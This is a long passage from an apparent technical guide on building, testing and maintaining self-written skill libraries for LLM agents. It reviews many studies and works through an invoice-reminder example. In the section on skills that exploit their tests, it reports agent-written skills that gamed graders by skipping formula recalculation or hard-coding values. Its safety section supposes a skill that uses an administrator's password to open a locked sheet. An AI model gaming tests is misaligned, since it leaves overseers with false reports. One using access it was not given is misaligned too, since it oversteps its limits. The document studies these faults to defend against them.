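6. ASI keeps the functions if the model judges the task solved, the run used at least one new function, and every call to a function changed the page.

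Step 4 guards against memorised answers. In one example, the agent had to count the reviews containing the word "satisfied", and the answer was 2. If the rewritten run still ended by sending "2" to the user, it would pass even if the new search function did nothing. ASI removes that last message, so the agent has to get the answer from what the function finds.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.4 percent of WebArena tasks with ASI, compared with 32.7 percent without skills and 36.3 percent with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that saves written steps without testing them. The agent also took fewer steps with ASI, because one function call can replace several clicks.

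A further test on the shopping site suggests that much of code's advantage comes from testing. With untested text skills, the agent scored 32.6 percent in this test (34.8 in the main results). When Wang and colleagues translated the tested programs back into text and let the agent read them as advice, it scored 39.0 percent. When the agent could run them as programs, it scored 40.1 percent. The translated skills were probably also clearer than the untested ones, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of testing. Still, the main advantage of code may be that it is easy to test.

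The drawback of the check is that the agent must do each task twice. A sandbox that resets makes the second attempt possible. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) compares learning methods in a setting where nothing can be replayed, so it had to drop the check from its version of ASI.

Text skills work better than code when conditions change. ASI learned a function for sorting products with a drop-down menu on a simulated shop, but the function was useless on the real Target site, which uses a sidebar. On real map sites, agents with text skills solved every task and agents with code solved 93.3 percent, although code did better on shops and forums. The researchers used only ten tasks per site, so these differences are uncertain. A SKILL.md package can hold both text and code. For the invoice skill, it makes sense to put the date comparison and arithmetic in a script, and to explain in written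 instructions how to recognise when a customer's note disputes a bill.

### One run or many, successes or failures

A skill written after a single run can be used immediately, but the writer cannot tell which details of the run mattered. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) waited until the agent had finished a set of practice tasks. For each run, a separate copy of the model proposed a patch, a small edit to the starting skill. Other copies merged the patches in groups of up to B. Merging |P| patches takes ⌈log_B |P|⌉ rounds, so 200 patches in groups of 10 would take three rounds. The merging model kept edits that recurred across runs and dropped those that seemed specific to one run.

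In one experiment, the agent started with Anthropic's own spreadsheet skill and practised on 200 tasks. On 200 different tasks, the larger of two Qwen models improved from 48.3 to 69.8 percent. Anthropic's skill lowered the smaller model's score from 19.0 to 9.7 percent, but the version revised from the larger model's runs raised it to 30.8 percent. When the larger model started instead from a draft it had written from general knowledge, practice raised its score from 26.2 to 40.2 percent.

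Ni and colleagues report their largest gain, 57.65 points, on questions about Wikipedia tables. This gain is over that weak draft, which scored 23.7 percent. Anthropic's skill scored 74.7 percent on the same questions without any practice, so the new skill beat the best available alternative by less than 7 points.

Merging the lessons took about 3 minutes, compared with 60 for editing the skill after each run. The larger model scored 65.8 percent with merging and 61.8 percent with one-at-a-time editing. The smaller model's results were mixed, with one-at-a-time editing ahead on two of three measures. The evidence that merging is faster and doesn't depend on the order of the runs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it produces better skills.

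Voyager and ASI write skills from successful runs. A successful run is good evidence that a sequence of actions can work, but it may include wasted steps or depend on an unsafe shortcut, which the agent then saves. It also doesn't show the mistakes the agent happened to avoid. Failed runs do show those mistakes, but the causes of failure are harder to identify. Trace2Skill gives failed runs to a model that can open the files, compare the output with the correct answer and try out a fix, and it discards any failure the model cannot explain. This only works when the correct answers are already available.

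In Trace2Skill's spreadsheet tests, lessons from both successful and failed runs gave the best average in three of four set-ups, and lessons from failures alone did best in the fourth. In mathematics, lessons from failures were the most dependable. On questions about scanned documents, lessons from the smaller model's successes beat lessons from its failures. Using both seems a sensible default, though it was not always best.

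Other methods try to learn more from each failure. *SkillGen* (2026) pairs a failed run with a successful one on a similar task and asks a model what differed, so any advice describes something the same agent has already done. *Experience Makes Skillful* (2026), a paper on medical agents, first discards runs that failed because of technical faults, repetitive runs, and successes too easy to learn from. It then ranks the rest, scoring runs higher if they are longer or used existing skills, and lower if they come from over-represented medical categories.

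### When to generalise

A system can turn experience into general advice either when it writes a skill or when it reads one. In the second approach, it stores past runs or notes on them, finds a few that resemble the new task, and leaves the agent to work out what applies. *Skill-Pro* argues that this makes the agent repeat the reasoning that skills were supposed to save, and uses up space in the model's context.

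Generalising when the skill is written has other advantages. The writer can compare many runs, but the reader sees only the few that the search returned. The work is done only once, and a tester can check the result before anyone relies on it, whereas advice that an agent improvises during a task goes unchecked.

Ni and colleagues compared a single merged skill with a memory that retrieved lessons from individual runs, using the same practice runs for both. The merged skill performed better. *Skill-Pro* merges suggestions from a batch of runs and filters out those specific to one run. It reports better performance than its baselines with a much smaller memory. Li's survey lists generalising at writing time as one of its seven main patterns.

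The evidence is decent but not conclusive. Both experiments come from people proposing a writing-time method. Replacing a searchable memory with one merged skill also changes more than the timing, because the agent can no longer retrieve the wrong entry and lessons from different runs can support one another. These changes may explain more of the benefit than the timing does.

Writing a skill early can also go wrong. Jiang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which agents succeeded slightly less often when they used skills they had written for themselves, and suggest that the skills contained incorrect or overly specific rules. The writer may also drop a detail that a later task needs, and an agent reading the skill cannot recover it. An easy fix is to keep the original trajectories in an archive, so that a model can go back to them and write the skill again.

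### Files or weights

All the methods described so far leave the model unchanged and save what it learns to files. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model. Its method, SAGE, rewards an agent for writing skills that help it later.

SAGE gives the agent two similar tasks in a row. Any function that the agent writes during the first is available in the second. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary rewards for the two tasks, between 0 and 1. Let s₁ and s₂ equal 1 when the agent fully solves the task and 0 otherwise, and let u equal 1 when it uses a skill from the first task in the second. The rewards are then:

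- first task: R₁ = r₁ + s₁ × s₂ × u
- second task: R₂ = r₂ + s₂ × u

The first formula gives the agent extra reward for writing a skill only if the agent solves both tasks and reuses the skill. The agent attempts each pair of tasks several times, and training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for that pair and less likely if it scores below.

The researchers used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with three similar tasks in each scenario. Before reinforcement learning, the model had to imitate successful runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAGE solved 72.0 percent of tasks with this preparation, but only 40.7 percent without any.

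| Training and library | Tasks solved | Scenarios with all three tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| Imitation only, with library | 55.2% | 41.7% | 11.4 | 1,340 |
| SAGE, library left empty | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, with library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

The trained model solved almost as many individual tasks with an empty library, so most of that ability was in its weights. The saved skills cut the number of steps by a quarter and made the agent more consistent across similar tasks. Much of the large saving in tokens over ordinary reinforcement learning came from imitating Claude, since the model's outputs were already that short before SAGE's own training began. Wang and colleagues also made skills easy to find by showing the agent only those from the same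 scenario. With more realistic search methods, it solved between 66.3 and 72.0 percent of tasks.

Training can teach a habit that prompting fails to produce. Before any training, the Qwen model solved 30.7 percent of tasks with its library and 34.7 percent without it. But training is expensive, ties the result to one model and, according to *Skill-Pro*, can erase older abilities. Nobody can reliably remove a single habit from a model's weights the way an operator can delete a bad step from a file. A small firm that wants an agent to send reminders therefore has little reason to train a model.

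### Writing the invoice skill

Suppose the firm's agent practises with the sandbox's date set to 1 June. On its first attempt it asks a customer for £900, and the verifier rejects the run because the customer has already paid part of the bill. The operator resets the sandbox, and the second attempt goes like this:

1. The agent lists unpaid invoices due before 1 June and finds invoice 1049, for £900, owed by Bexley Print.
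2. It opens the payments sheet and finds that Bexley paid £400 in May.
3. It looks for Bexley's email address in the ledger, but the field is blank.
4. It opens the contacts sheet and finds accounts@bexley.invalid.
5. It emails a reminder for £500, and the fake mail server accepts it.

A careless writer could turn this into the following skill:

```
Send payment reminders
1. Find Bexley Print in the ledger.
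2. Look for the email address in the ledger.
3. If it is blank, open the contacts sheet.
4. Email accounts@bexley.invalid: "You owe £500 on invoice 1049."
5. Report that all reminders have been sent.
```

This skill would pass if the agent repeated the same task in a reset sandbox. In real use it would keep demanding £500 from Bexley after the debt was paid and never contact anyone else. Step 2 is a needless search, step 4 hard-codes the answer, and step 5 reports success whatever happened. The agent learned from its failed attempt to subtract earlier payments, but the skill records only the result, £500.

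A better version separates what changes from what stays the same:

```
send_overdue_reminders(cutoff_date)

Use when: an authorised person asks for payment reminders.
Before starting: check that the ledger, payments and contacts
  sheets open, and that cutoff_date is not in the future.
  If any check fails, stop and report it.

1. List invoices due before cutoff_date.
2. Subtract payments. Drop invoices with nothing left to pay.
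3. Set aside disputed invoices for a person to review.
4. Group the remaining invoices by customer.
5. Find each address in the contacts sheet. If there is none,
   record the customer as skipped. Do not guess.
6. Send each customer one email listing invoices and balances.

Stop when: every customer has had one email or is recorded as
  skipped, or when a service fails twice.
Return: emails accepted, emails rejected, and customers skipped,
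  with the reason for each.
```

The cut-off date is now a parameter, and the agent looks up names, amounts and addresses each time. The preconditions catch a missing sheet before any email goes out. The stopping rule counts a customer without an address as handled. SAGE saves a function if it runs without error. That would not be enough here, because a function that sends a demand for the wrong amount also runs without error.

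Several faults in the careless version are common. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues compared text skills with ASI's programs, they found needless steps, details left over from one example, and separate jobs mixed together. One skill was described as a search for gaming accessories, though its steps would have worked for any product. Another combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list, which would mislead an agent whose task was to put the product in its cart. A skill can also be too vague to follow, such as "check the amounts carefully". *Experience Makes Skillful* therefore accepts a skill only if it has a clear trigger and concrete steps.

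The better version also contains rules that could not have come from the Bexley run, which involved no disputed bills and no customer with two invoices. *AECG* (2026) allows only actions from the main run in the procedure, but lets other runs add limits on when to use the skill and what to avoid. Another run could therefore add a warning about disputed invoices, but not a step that groups invoices by customer. Trace2Skill would allow both if they recurred often enough. But it favors common patterns, and disputes may appear in only one or two practice runs, so the merging model could discard the rule about disputes as a quirk. The firm should write that rule in by hand, or put more disputed invoices in the practice ledger.

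## Testing a skill before it enters the library

The invoice skill is now in the holding area and must pass an admission test. An agent will use it on some tasks in a fresh sandbox, and a verifier will judge the results. The test should run on the same model that will later use the skill. In *SkillGen*'s experiments, a skill written for one model made another model perform worse in 30 percent of 120 comparisons.

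### Kinds of admission test

The table lists the usual tests, roughly from strongest to weakest. Held-out tasks are tasks that played no part in writing the skill.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Suits text-only skills? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check of the resulting state | Wrong or missing results, however the agent reached them | Anything outside the compared state, including what the agent read | Yes |
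| Unit tests | Errors in a script's calculations or its handling of odd inputs | Errors in the written instructions, and cases nobody thought of | No |
| Replay of the source task | A skill that fails even on the task it came from | Names, paths and numbers copied from that task | Yes |
| Held-out tasks | A skill that is too narrow, or that spoils work the agent could already do | Rare situations that the set does not include | Yes |
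| A judging model | Vague steps, missing steps, poor tone | Errors that look plausible | Yes |
| The agent's own opinion | Slips that are obvious on a second reading | The misunderstanding that caused the mistake | Yes, but weak |

The ranking is rough because replay and held-out tasks only determine what the agent attempts, and a test also needs a way to judge each attempt. The most convincing test runs the skill on held-out tasks and checks the resulting state.

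*EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) used a benchmark of this kind, in which an agent serves simulated bank customers. On some tasks, the verifier compares the bank's final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The firm can check its fake mailbox in the same way. It made up the ledger, so it can work out in advance who should get a message, for which invoices and for how much. The verifier should compare the whole mailbox with this list. If it only checks that every overdue customer got a message, a skill that emails everyone will pass. The verifier should also compare the mail account's settings before and after the run, because a skill could send all the right messages and still add a forwarding rule.

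Unit tests suit the scripted part of the invoice skill. They can check how the script handles a part-payment, an overpayment, or an invoice due on the cut-off date, but not whether the agent will recognise a dispute in a customer's note. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs any tests in a skill package in a sandbox and blocks registration until they pass. The agent patches the skill after each failure. A package without tests gets weaker checks, such as whether it runs at all and how the source run went.

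Only 4 of the 50 skill packages that the system created had tests, and 45 consisted of a SKILL.md file alone. The agent's score on 75 tasks rose from 47.0 to 53.4 percent with these skills, but this is very weak evidence that unit tests help, because so few of the skills had any.

Lin and colleagues also scored each skill on the task it came from, and acknowledge that this may overstate the gains. Even so, one skill reduced the agent's success on its source task, controlling a simulated heating system, from four of five runs to one of five. The skill contained a calibration routine that suited the noise in the original run. At that success rate, a single replay would miss the problem about one time in five.

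Replay is more useful after a change to an existing skill. *ScienceCUA* (2026) describes a system that merged two revised versions of a skill for drawing mathematical surfaces. The system first reran both source tasks to check that the merged skill could still do what each version did. It then tried the skill on tasks that had not contributed to either version.

Sometimes even a sandboxed trial is impractical. *TeleTune* (2026) tests edits on recordings of past runs and keeps an edit only if it improves the score on recordings set aside for testing. The firm could test parts of its skill on reminders its bookkeeper has already sent. But a recording can't show what would have happened if the agent had done something else.

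Judging models need even less computation. *EvoGuard* (2026) describes one that compares the text of a new skill with the text of the current one and predicts which will work better. It was trained on the results of a single round of real trials. On pairs of skills it had not encountered in training, it picked the better one 95.0 percent of the time. But it never runs the skill, so I expect it to do worse on faults unlike those in its training data.

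### Evidence that testing improves skills

*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 85 tasks from SkillsBench, each with hidden tests that determine whether the agent has succeeded. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 reads background documents, writes a skill for the task and uses it. A second model session, the surrogate verifier, then writes its own tests. It has the task, the input files and the agent's output, but not the skill, the agent's reasoning or the hidden tests. If the output fails any of its tests, the verifier explains the likely cause and the agent revises the skill. If it passes them all, the hidden tests run in a fresh environment and return only a pass or a fail. After a fail, the verifier writes harder tests.

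| Set-up | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No skill | 30.6% |
| The agent drafts, tests and revises its own skills | 34.1% |
| Full method without the surrogate verifier | 41.1% |
| Background documents only, no skill | 42.4% |
| Skills written by people | 53.5% |
| Full method | 71.1% |

Without the surrogate verifier, the agent could revise its skill up to five times, but each time it learned only that the hidden tests had failed. It did no better than an agent that just read the documents. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning what went wrong. The agent's own judgment of its skills added little, even though it tested and revised them at least three times.

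The 30-point difference warrants some caution. The 41.1 and 42.4 percent figures come from single runs, whereas the others are averages of five. The full method also allowed more revisions, though the average task needed only 4.1 rounds of checking. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues wrote and scored each skill on the same task, and kept the version that did best on the hidden tests. Their result shows that good feedback helps while an agent is writing a skill, but not how well the skill would work on new tasks, which is what matters for a library.

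The surrogate verifier also made mistakes, both in what it accepted and in what it rejected. One task was to find a planet's orbital period, correct to five decimal places, from telescope data. The verifier accepted anything within 1 percent, so a skill passed all 15 of its tests but only three of the four hidden ones. Two rounds later, the verifier rejected a better answer, 3.24156 days, because its own cruder method gave 3.24158. Model-written tests are good for finding faults, but when the correct answer is known, it should determine whether a skill passes.

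Other systems use held-out tasks to choose between versions of a skill. *EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) kept a small group of the best versions of an agent and added a new version only if it outscored the weakest member on a validation set. On questions about US Treasury bulletins, the agent's accuracy rose from 60.6 percent to 65.8 percent in the best single run, and combining skills from several runs raised it to 67.9 percent. On a benchmark of difficult web searches, accuracy rose from 26.6 to 38.7 percent. A search skill learned on that benchmark also raised accuracy on a different one from 43.5 to 48.8 percent without any changes, so it was useful beyond its original questions.

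Each of these figures comes from a single run. The validation set for the Treasury questions contained only 17 questions, each worth up to 5.9 points, so one lucky answer could decide whether a skill stayed.

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule. An edited skill must score higher than the current one on a set of selection tasks, and ties are rejected. The final score comes from a third set of tasks that is not used to write or select edits. GPT-5.5's average score across six benchmarks rose from 58.8 to 82.3 percent, and between one and four edits were accepted on each benchmark. The model that proposes edits also receives the rejected ones as examples of what not to try again. Removing this feedback lowered scores by 1.6 to 4.6 points on three benchmarks.

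No published comparison tests EvoSkill or SkillOpt without its selection rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from selection. *SkillGen* has better evidence. Its system revises a skill up to eight times and keeps the best version. By the eighth round, the latest version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version so far raised it by 8.1. Some of that gap is luck, because the system picked the best version using the same tasks on which it was measured. But in a separate experiment, the full system also beat one without the final pass mark on every combination of model and dataset.

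Huang and colleagues, including Alzubi, who also worked on the original EvoSkill, argue that scores are so noisy that a keep-if-better rule will reject good edits. Their new system accepts every revision while it is learning. On a difficult spreadsheet benchmark, its skills passed 126 of 312 attempts, compared with 102 for SkillOpt's. However, their system could also read the correct workbooks for its practice tasks. When both systems learned only whether each attempt had passed, its skills passed 105 and SkillOpt's passed 107. *EvoGuard* reports that adopting every new skill gave a score of 45.5 percent, against 36.7 percent with no skills, so accepting everything can still be better than having no skills.

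I think the disagreement matters less for a firm than for a researcher. A model can keep unproven edits while it works on a skill in the sandbox, as long as the finished skill passes a proper test before other agents can load it.

### Testing the invoice skill

Suppose the firm creates 40 held-out tasks, each with a new ledger. The agent does every task twice from the same starting state, once with the skill and once without. It passes 24 tasks without the skill and 31 with it.

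| | Passes with the skill | Fails with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes without the skill** | 21 | 3 |
| **Fails without the skill** | 10 | 6 |

*SkillGen* counts the tasks that a skill repairs and subtracts those it breaks. With 10 tasks repaired and 3 broken out of 40, the net gain is (10 − 3) / 40 = 0.175, or 17.5 percentage points. Subtracting the pass rate without the skill from the pass rate with it gives the same number (77.5 − 60), but doesn't show that the agent can no longer do three tasks it could do before.

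Could this be luck? The 27 tasks with the same result both times can't tell us whether the skill helps or hurts, so a sign test ignores them and looks at the 13 that changed. If the skill made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a break, like 13 tosses of a coin. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sequences. Of these, 286 contain exactly 10 repairs, 78 contain 11, 13 contain 12, and 1 contains 13. The chance of 10 or more repairs is therefore 378 / 8,192, or 0.046. Since a result this lopsided in the other direction would have been just as surprising, we double it:

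p = 2 × 378 / 8,192 ≈ 0.09

A skill with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 9 percent of the time. This is suggestive but doesn't meet the usual 5 percent standard. If the firm ran 80 tasks and got the same proportions, with 20 repaired and 6 broken, that chance would fall to about 0.9 percent.

Published admission rules are much more lenient than this. Suppose a useless skill changes 13 results, each equally likely to get better or worse. A rule that accepts any net improvement would admit it half the time. SkillGen requires a net gain of at least two tasks or 5 percent of the tasks, whichever is larger. With 40 tasks, this rule would still admit the useless skill 29 percent of the time. Testing several versions increases the chance that one passes by luck. If eight useless versions had independent results, at least one would pass about 94 percent of the time. The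 firm should therefore use one set of tasks to choose a version and a fresh set for the final test.

In SkillGen's own results, some skills passed the admission test but then broke more new tasks than they repaired. One skill for simulated household tasks repaired 51 and broke 57. Another, for predicting the yield of chemical reactions, had been tested on only about nine tasks before admission, and it repaired 3 and broke 10. The rule rejected other bad skills, including one that would have lowered a small model's score on programming problems from 25.3 to 16.0 percent.

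Repeating each task also helps. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) runs every validation task three times, averages the results for each task, and then averages across tasks. A new version replaces the original only if its score is strictly higher, and a version with any missing results can't qualify. But repeated runs of the same task aren't independent, so running 40 tasks three times provides less information than running 120 different tasks. In Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet experiments, an agent without skills failed all three attempts on about nine in ten of the tasks it failed at least once, so more repeats would mostly have confirmed the same failures.

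The firm should also include tasks that don't call for the invoice skill, such as thanking a customer for a payment. Agents usually see the names and short descriptions of all available skills. *The Regression Tax* (2026) investigates cases in which a skill's description changes an agent's behavior even though the agent never opens the skill. A test that forces the agent to load the invoice skill each time would miss such cases, as well as a description so vague that the agent never loads the skill. It is better to install the skill as usual and let the agent choose whether to load it.

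Finally, someone should read the three runs that the skill broke. If the agent overlooked a customer each time, the firm may decide that the ten runs the skill fixed outweigh these three failures. If the agent demanded money from someone who had already paid, the firm should fix the skill and test it again, whatever the net gain.

### Skills that exploit their tests

A skill can pass because the test is faulty. An earlier version of Huang and colleagues' system learned to repair spreadsheets. A workbook stores the last computed result next to each formula, and the grader compared these stored results with the correct workbook without recalculating the formulas. The system discovered this and wrote a skill with instructions to correct the text of the formulas but never recalculate them. Huang and colleagues have since replaced the grader with one that recalculates every formula first.

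SkillOpt learned a milder version of the same trick. One of its spreadsheet rules is to write fixed values into the cells instead of relying on Excel to recalculate, even when the request mentions formulas, because the grader reads values. A person who asks for a formula usually wants a total that updates, and under this rule would get a number that goes out of date. Yang and colleagues present the rule as sensible procedure, and it may be for some uses. In the run that produced it, the score on the final test tasks rose from 40.4 to 78.9 percent, but Yang and colleagues did not measure how much of that came from the rule.

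Held-out tasks can't expose this kind of skill if the same grader marks them. The most reliable sign is that the score drops when somebody checks the same output in a different way, for example by changing a number in the spreadsheet to see whether the total updates. The skill's text can also reveal the problem if it mentions the grader or relies on file names from the test. Lin and colleagues read all 50 of their system's packages to check for this and found no stored answers, but some skills assumed the file names, folders or ranges of numbers from the original run. A score that rises much more on practice tasks than on held-out ones, as happened in two of Huang and colleagues' runs, is another reason to inspect a skill, though it may only mean that the skill is too narrow.

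There are three main remedies:

- Hide the tests. In CoEvoSkills, the agent learns only whether the hidden tests passed. Even a single pass or fail gives something away, so the number of attempts needs a limit. Zhang and colleagues allowed five.
- Use fresh task instances. The firm can generate a new ledger for each test, with different customers, sums, dates and disputes, so that a memorised answer will fail.
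- Keep the verifier where the agent can't edit it. In EvoSkill v2, the user supplies the grader, and the division into practice and test tasks is final before the system writes its first skill. The agent that writes the skills works on a machine that never receives the grader, the held-out tasks or their scores.

None of these would have fixed the spreadsheet grader, which was wrong and outside the agent's control. The firm should therefore test its own verifier with incorrect results before using it. It can submit an empty mailbox, a mailbox with a message to every customer, and one with messages to the right customers that state the wrong sums. The verifier should reject all three. It should also ignore the skill's own count of emails sent, since a faulty script can return a perfect list without sending anything.

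### A useful skill can still be unsafe

The tests so far measure whether a skill helps the agent finish its work. Jiang and colleagues list safety as a separate thing to verify, and the two can conflict. Suppose some practice customers' addresses are stored only in a locked contacts sheet. A skill that opens the sheet with an administrator's password will repair those tasks and raise the net gain. It will also pass the verifier, because the mailbox will contain exactly the right messages.

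The firm could count harmful actions as well as failures. Suppose it finds none in the 40 runs with the skill, and all nine failures were reminders that the agent didn't send. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of harmful runs is r, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, we set this chance to 0.05 and solve for r:

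r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a skill did something harmful in 7.2 percent of runs, a test of 40 runs would still have a 5 percent chance of finding no harm. At that rate, a firm that ran the skill once a week to send reminders could expect nearly four harmful runs a year.

The limit is approximately 3/n for n harmless runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation gives 7.5 percent for 40 runs and becomes more accurate as n grows. The firm would need 299 harmless runs to bring the limit below 1 percent and about 3,000 to bring it below 0.1 percent.

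These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use, and if the verifier detects any harm. Running the same 40 ledgers eight times produces 320 runs, but gives less assurance than running 320 different ledgers once each. If no ledger contains a hidden instruction from an attacker, even 3,000 harmless runs do not show how the agent would respond to one.

*SkillGen* acknowledges that its checks cover only the tasks it tested, and recommends separate safety tests, human review, access controls and monitoring. The firm's safety tests should include tempting shortcuts, such as the locked sheet, and should pass an agent that stops and reports the problem. They also need a different pass rule, because repairing ten tasks shouldn't make up for misusing a password once. Skills that agents write for themselves also need a safety review, packages from outside need scanning, and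 both should start real work under supervision.

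## Storing, finding and maintaining skills

Once the invoice skill passes its admission test, it joins a library from which agents will load it for months. The firm then has to make sure that agents can find the skill when a task calls for it, and that it keeps working as the ledger, the mail provider and the model change. Both get harder as libraries grow, and public ones are growing fast. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of listed skills that rose from 2,179 to 40,285 in under three weeks early in 2026. Zhou and colleagues list one platform, SkillsMP, with more than 700,000.

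### The SKILL.md package

The invoice skill might occupy a folder like this:

```
send-overdue-reminders/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/balances.py
  data/email-template.txt
```

SKILL.md opens with a name and a description, and the written procedure follows:

```
name: send-overdue-reminders
description: Emails each customer one reminder listing their
  overdue invoices. Use when an authorised person asks for
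  payment reminders. Not for new invoices or receipts.
```

The agent loads the package in stages, a design that developers call progressive disclosure:

1. At the start of a session, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill.
2. If the agent judges that a skill fits the task, it opens SKILL.md and reads the full instructions.
3. It runs a script or opens a data file only when the instructions call for it.

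*SkillRouter* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 78,000 public skills and found a median of 21 words in the description and 704 in the body. With 1,000 typical skills, a model that loads only the descriptions at first would start with roughly 21,000 words instead of 700,000.

Even the short descriptions add up, because every call to the model includes the list. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an average run used 485,000 input tokens with only the relevant skills installed, and 1.95 million after the researchers added 1,000 irrelevant ones. According to *The Router Within* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex limits this list to 2 percent of the context window (the text a model can take in at once) and trims the rest. Liu and colleagues' figures work out at about 36 tokens per skill, so the limit would leave room for about 110 skills in a 200,000-token window.

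When a package mixes text and code, the two have to stay consistent, as Zhou and colleagues note. If somebody changes `balances.py` to return pence but leaves the instructions in SKILL.md written for pounds, the agent will ask a customer who owes £500 for £50,000.

### The library record

The package explains how to do the job, but the firm also needs to know where the skill came from and why anyone trusted it. Yubo Li's survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* adds three parts to the definition by Jiang and colleagues:

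S_t = (C, π, T, R, φ, ν, ≺)

The subscript t marks the skill at one moment. φ describes how someone can edit it, ν is the check that a new version must pass, and ≺ shows which version replaced which. Ordinary version control records edits and who made them, but not normally the practice run or test result that justified accepting the skill. The firm needs that evidence when a skill goes wrong.

Suppose the firm ran the larger test of 80 ledgers and then admitted the skill. Its record might look like this:

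| Field | Entry for the invoice skill | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1.2.0, replaces 1.1.0 | Going back to an earlier version |
| Content hash | `9f2c…41ab`, calculated over every file in the folder | Detecting any change since the test |
| Provenance | Drafted from practice runs 2 and 7; bookkeeper added the rule on disputes; owner approved it on 19 June | Tracing a bad step to its origin |
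| Tests passed | 80 held-out ledgers, 20 repaired and 6 broken; all unit tests; names of the model and harness | Repeating the test later |
| Declared permissions | Read the ledger, payments and contacts sheets; send from the accounts mailbox | Setting the skill's access |
| Dependencies | Python 3.12; the sheets' column names; the `read-ledger` skill, version 2 | Knowing which changes call for a retest |

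A content hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the files, and changing a single character produces a different one. The harness can recalculate the hash before loading the skill and refuse a package if it doesn't match the recorded one. The record has to be stored where the agent can't change it, or whoever altered the skill could alter the hash too. The permissions entry restricts the skill only if the harness enforces it.

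### Finding a skill by its description

With staged loading, the agent picks skills from a list of descriptions. It picks less accurately as the list grows, though published figures differ on how quickly. In a controlled test reported in Yubo Li's survey, models chose the right skill about 96 to 98 percent of the time from libraries of 16 to 32 skills, 92 percent with 64, 78 percent with 128 and 64 percent with 256.

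The survey credits these figures to Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, but that paper reports a much steeper fall. It gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a task and a list of 5 to 200 invented skills, and asked for the identifier of the right one. Accuracy was above 90 percent with up to 20 skills and about 20 percent with 200. For a library of n skills, the results fit this curve:

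accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

Here α is the accuracy in a small library, about 0.97. κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved, which is 92 skills for GPT-4o-mini and 84 for GPT-4o. γ sets how sharply accuracy falls, and is 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.56 for GPT-4o. The curve gives an accuracy of about 60 percent at 64 skills and a third at 128, and the paper's tests didn't include a library of 256. The survey's numbers therefore can't come from these results, though they may come from another version of the paper. Both sets of numbers show a serious decline in accuracy between a few dozen skills and a few hundred. Neither gives a threshold that a firm should rely on, particularly with newer models.

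Similar skills cause much of the difficulty in choosing the right one. With 20 clearly different skills, both models in Xiaoxiao Li's test always chose correctly. When the 20 consisted of ten skills and a look-alike for each, such as "calculate sum" and "compute average", accuracy fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. A firm could have this problem with only two skills, if one is described as "send payment reminders" and the other as "contact customers about invoices".

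Newer models are better at choosing skills from a long list, but they often fail to choose any while working on a task. Liu and colleagues gave three models 82 tasks with the right skills always installed, and varied only the number of irrelevant ones. With no irrelevant skills, the agents loaded 73.6 percent of the skills they needed. With 1,000, they loaded 27.4 percent, and in about half the runs they loaded no skills at all. When the same models only had to pick skills from the full list, without doing the task, they found 73.9 percent of the skills needed.

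Irrelevant skills reduced the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts from 51.6 to 38.6 percent. The three models averaged 29.2 percent without any skills, so the irrelevant ones cancelled more than half of the benefit. The problem can be harder to see in strong models, because they can work out a solution themselves. On a smaller set of tasks, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 loaded fell from 81.3 to 30.9 percent, but its success rate fell by less than 3 percentage points.

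The content of irrelevant entries keeps agents from loading the skills they need more than the length of the list does. In a follow-up on ten tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant entries with meaningless placeholders of about the same length, and the share of needed skills loaded rose from 18.6 to 63.9 percent. Telling the agent to consider its skills before starting raised the share only to 44.6 percent. *Skill-Use* (2026) also found that agents with 10 to 30 skills usually failed by loading no skill, and seldom by loading the wrong one.

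A sensible remedy is to choose the skills in a separate step and give the agent only those. With 100 irrelevant skills, this raised the success rate in Liu and colleagues' main test from 49.4 to 54.9 percent. With 1,000, it cut the tokens per run by almost three-quarters. But an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs a skill that wasn't selected. A firm with a dozen distinct skills probably doesn't need this step, and can name the invoice skill in its weekly request for reminders.

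### Full text, hierarchies and dependency graphs

A separate search program can read whole skills without putting them in the agent's context. SkillRouter does this for a collection of about 80,000 skills. One small model turns each skill's name, description and body into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the task. The program picks the 20 skills whose numbers are closest to the task's, and a second small model ranks them by comparing each one's text with the task. The search takes about half a second.

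SkillRouter ranked a needed skill first 74.0 percent of the time on 75 tasks. The best system built from untrained models did so 68.0 percent of the time, with 13 times as many parameters. Access to the body of each skill made a much larger difference. When Zheng and colleagues limited three search systems to names and descriptions, accuracy fell from 64–74 percent to 24–27 percent.

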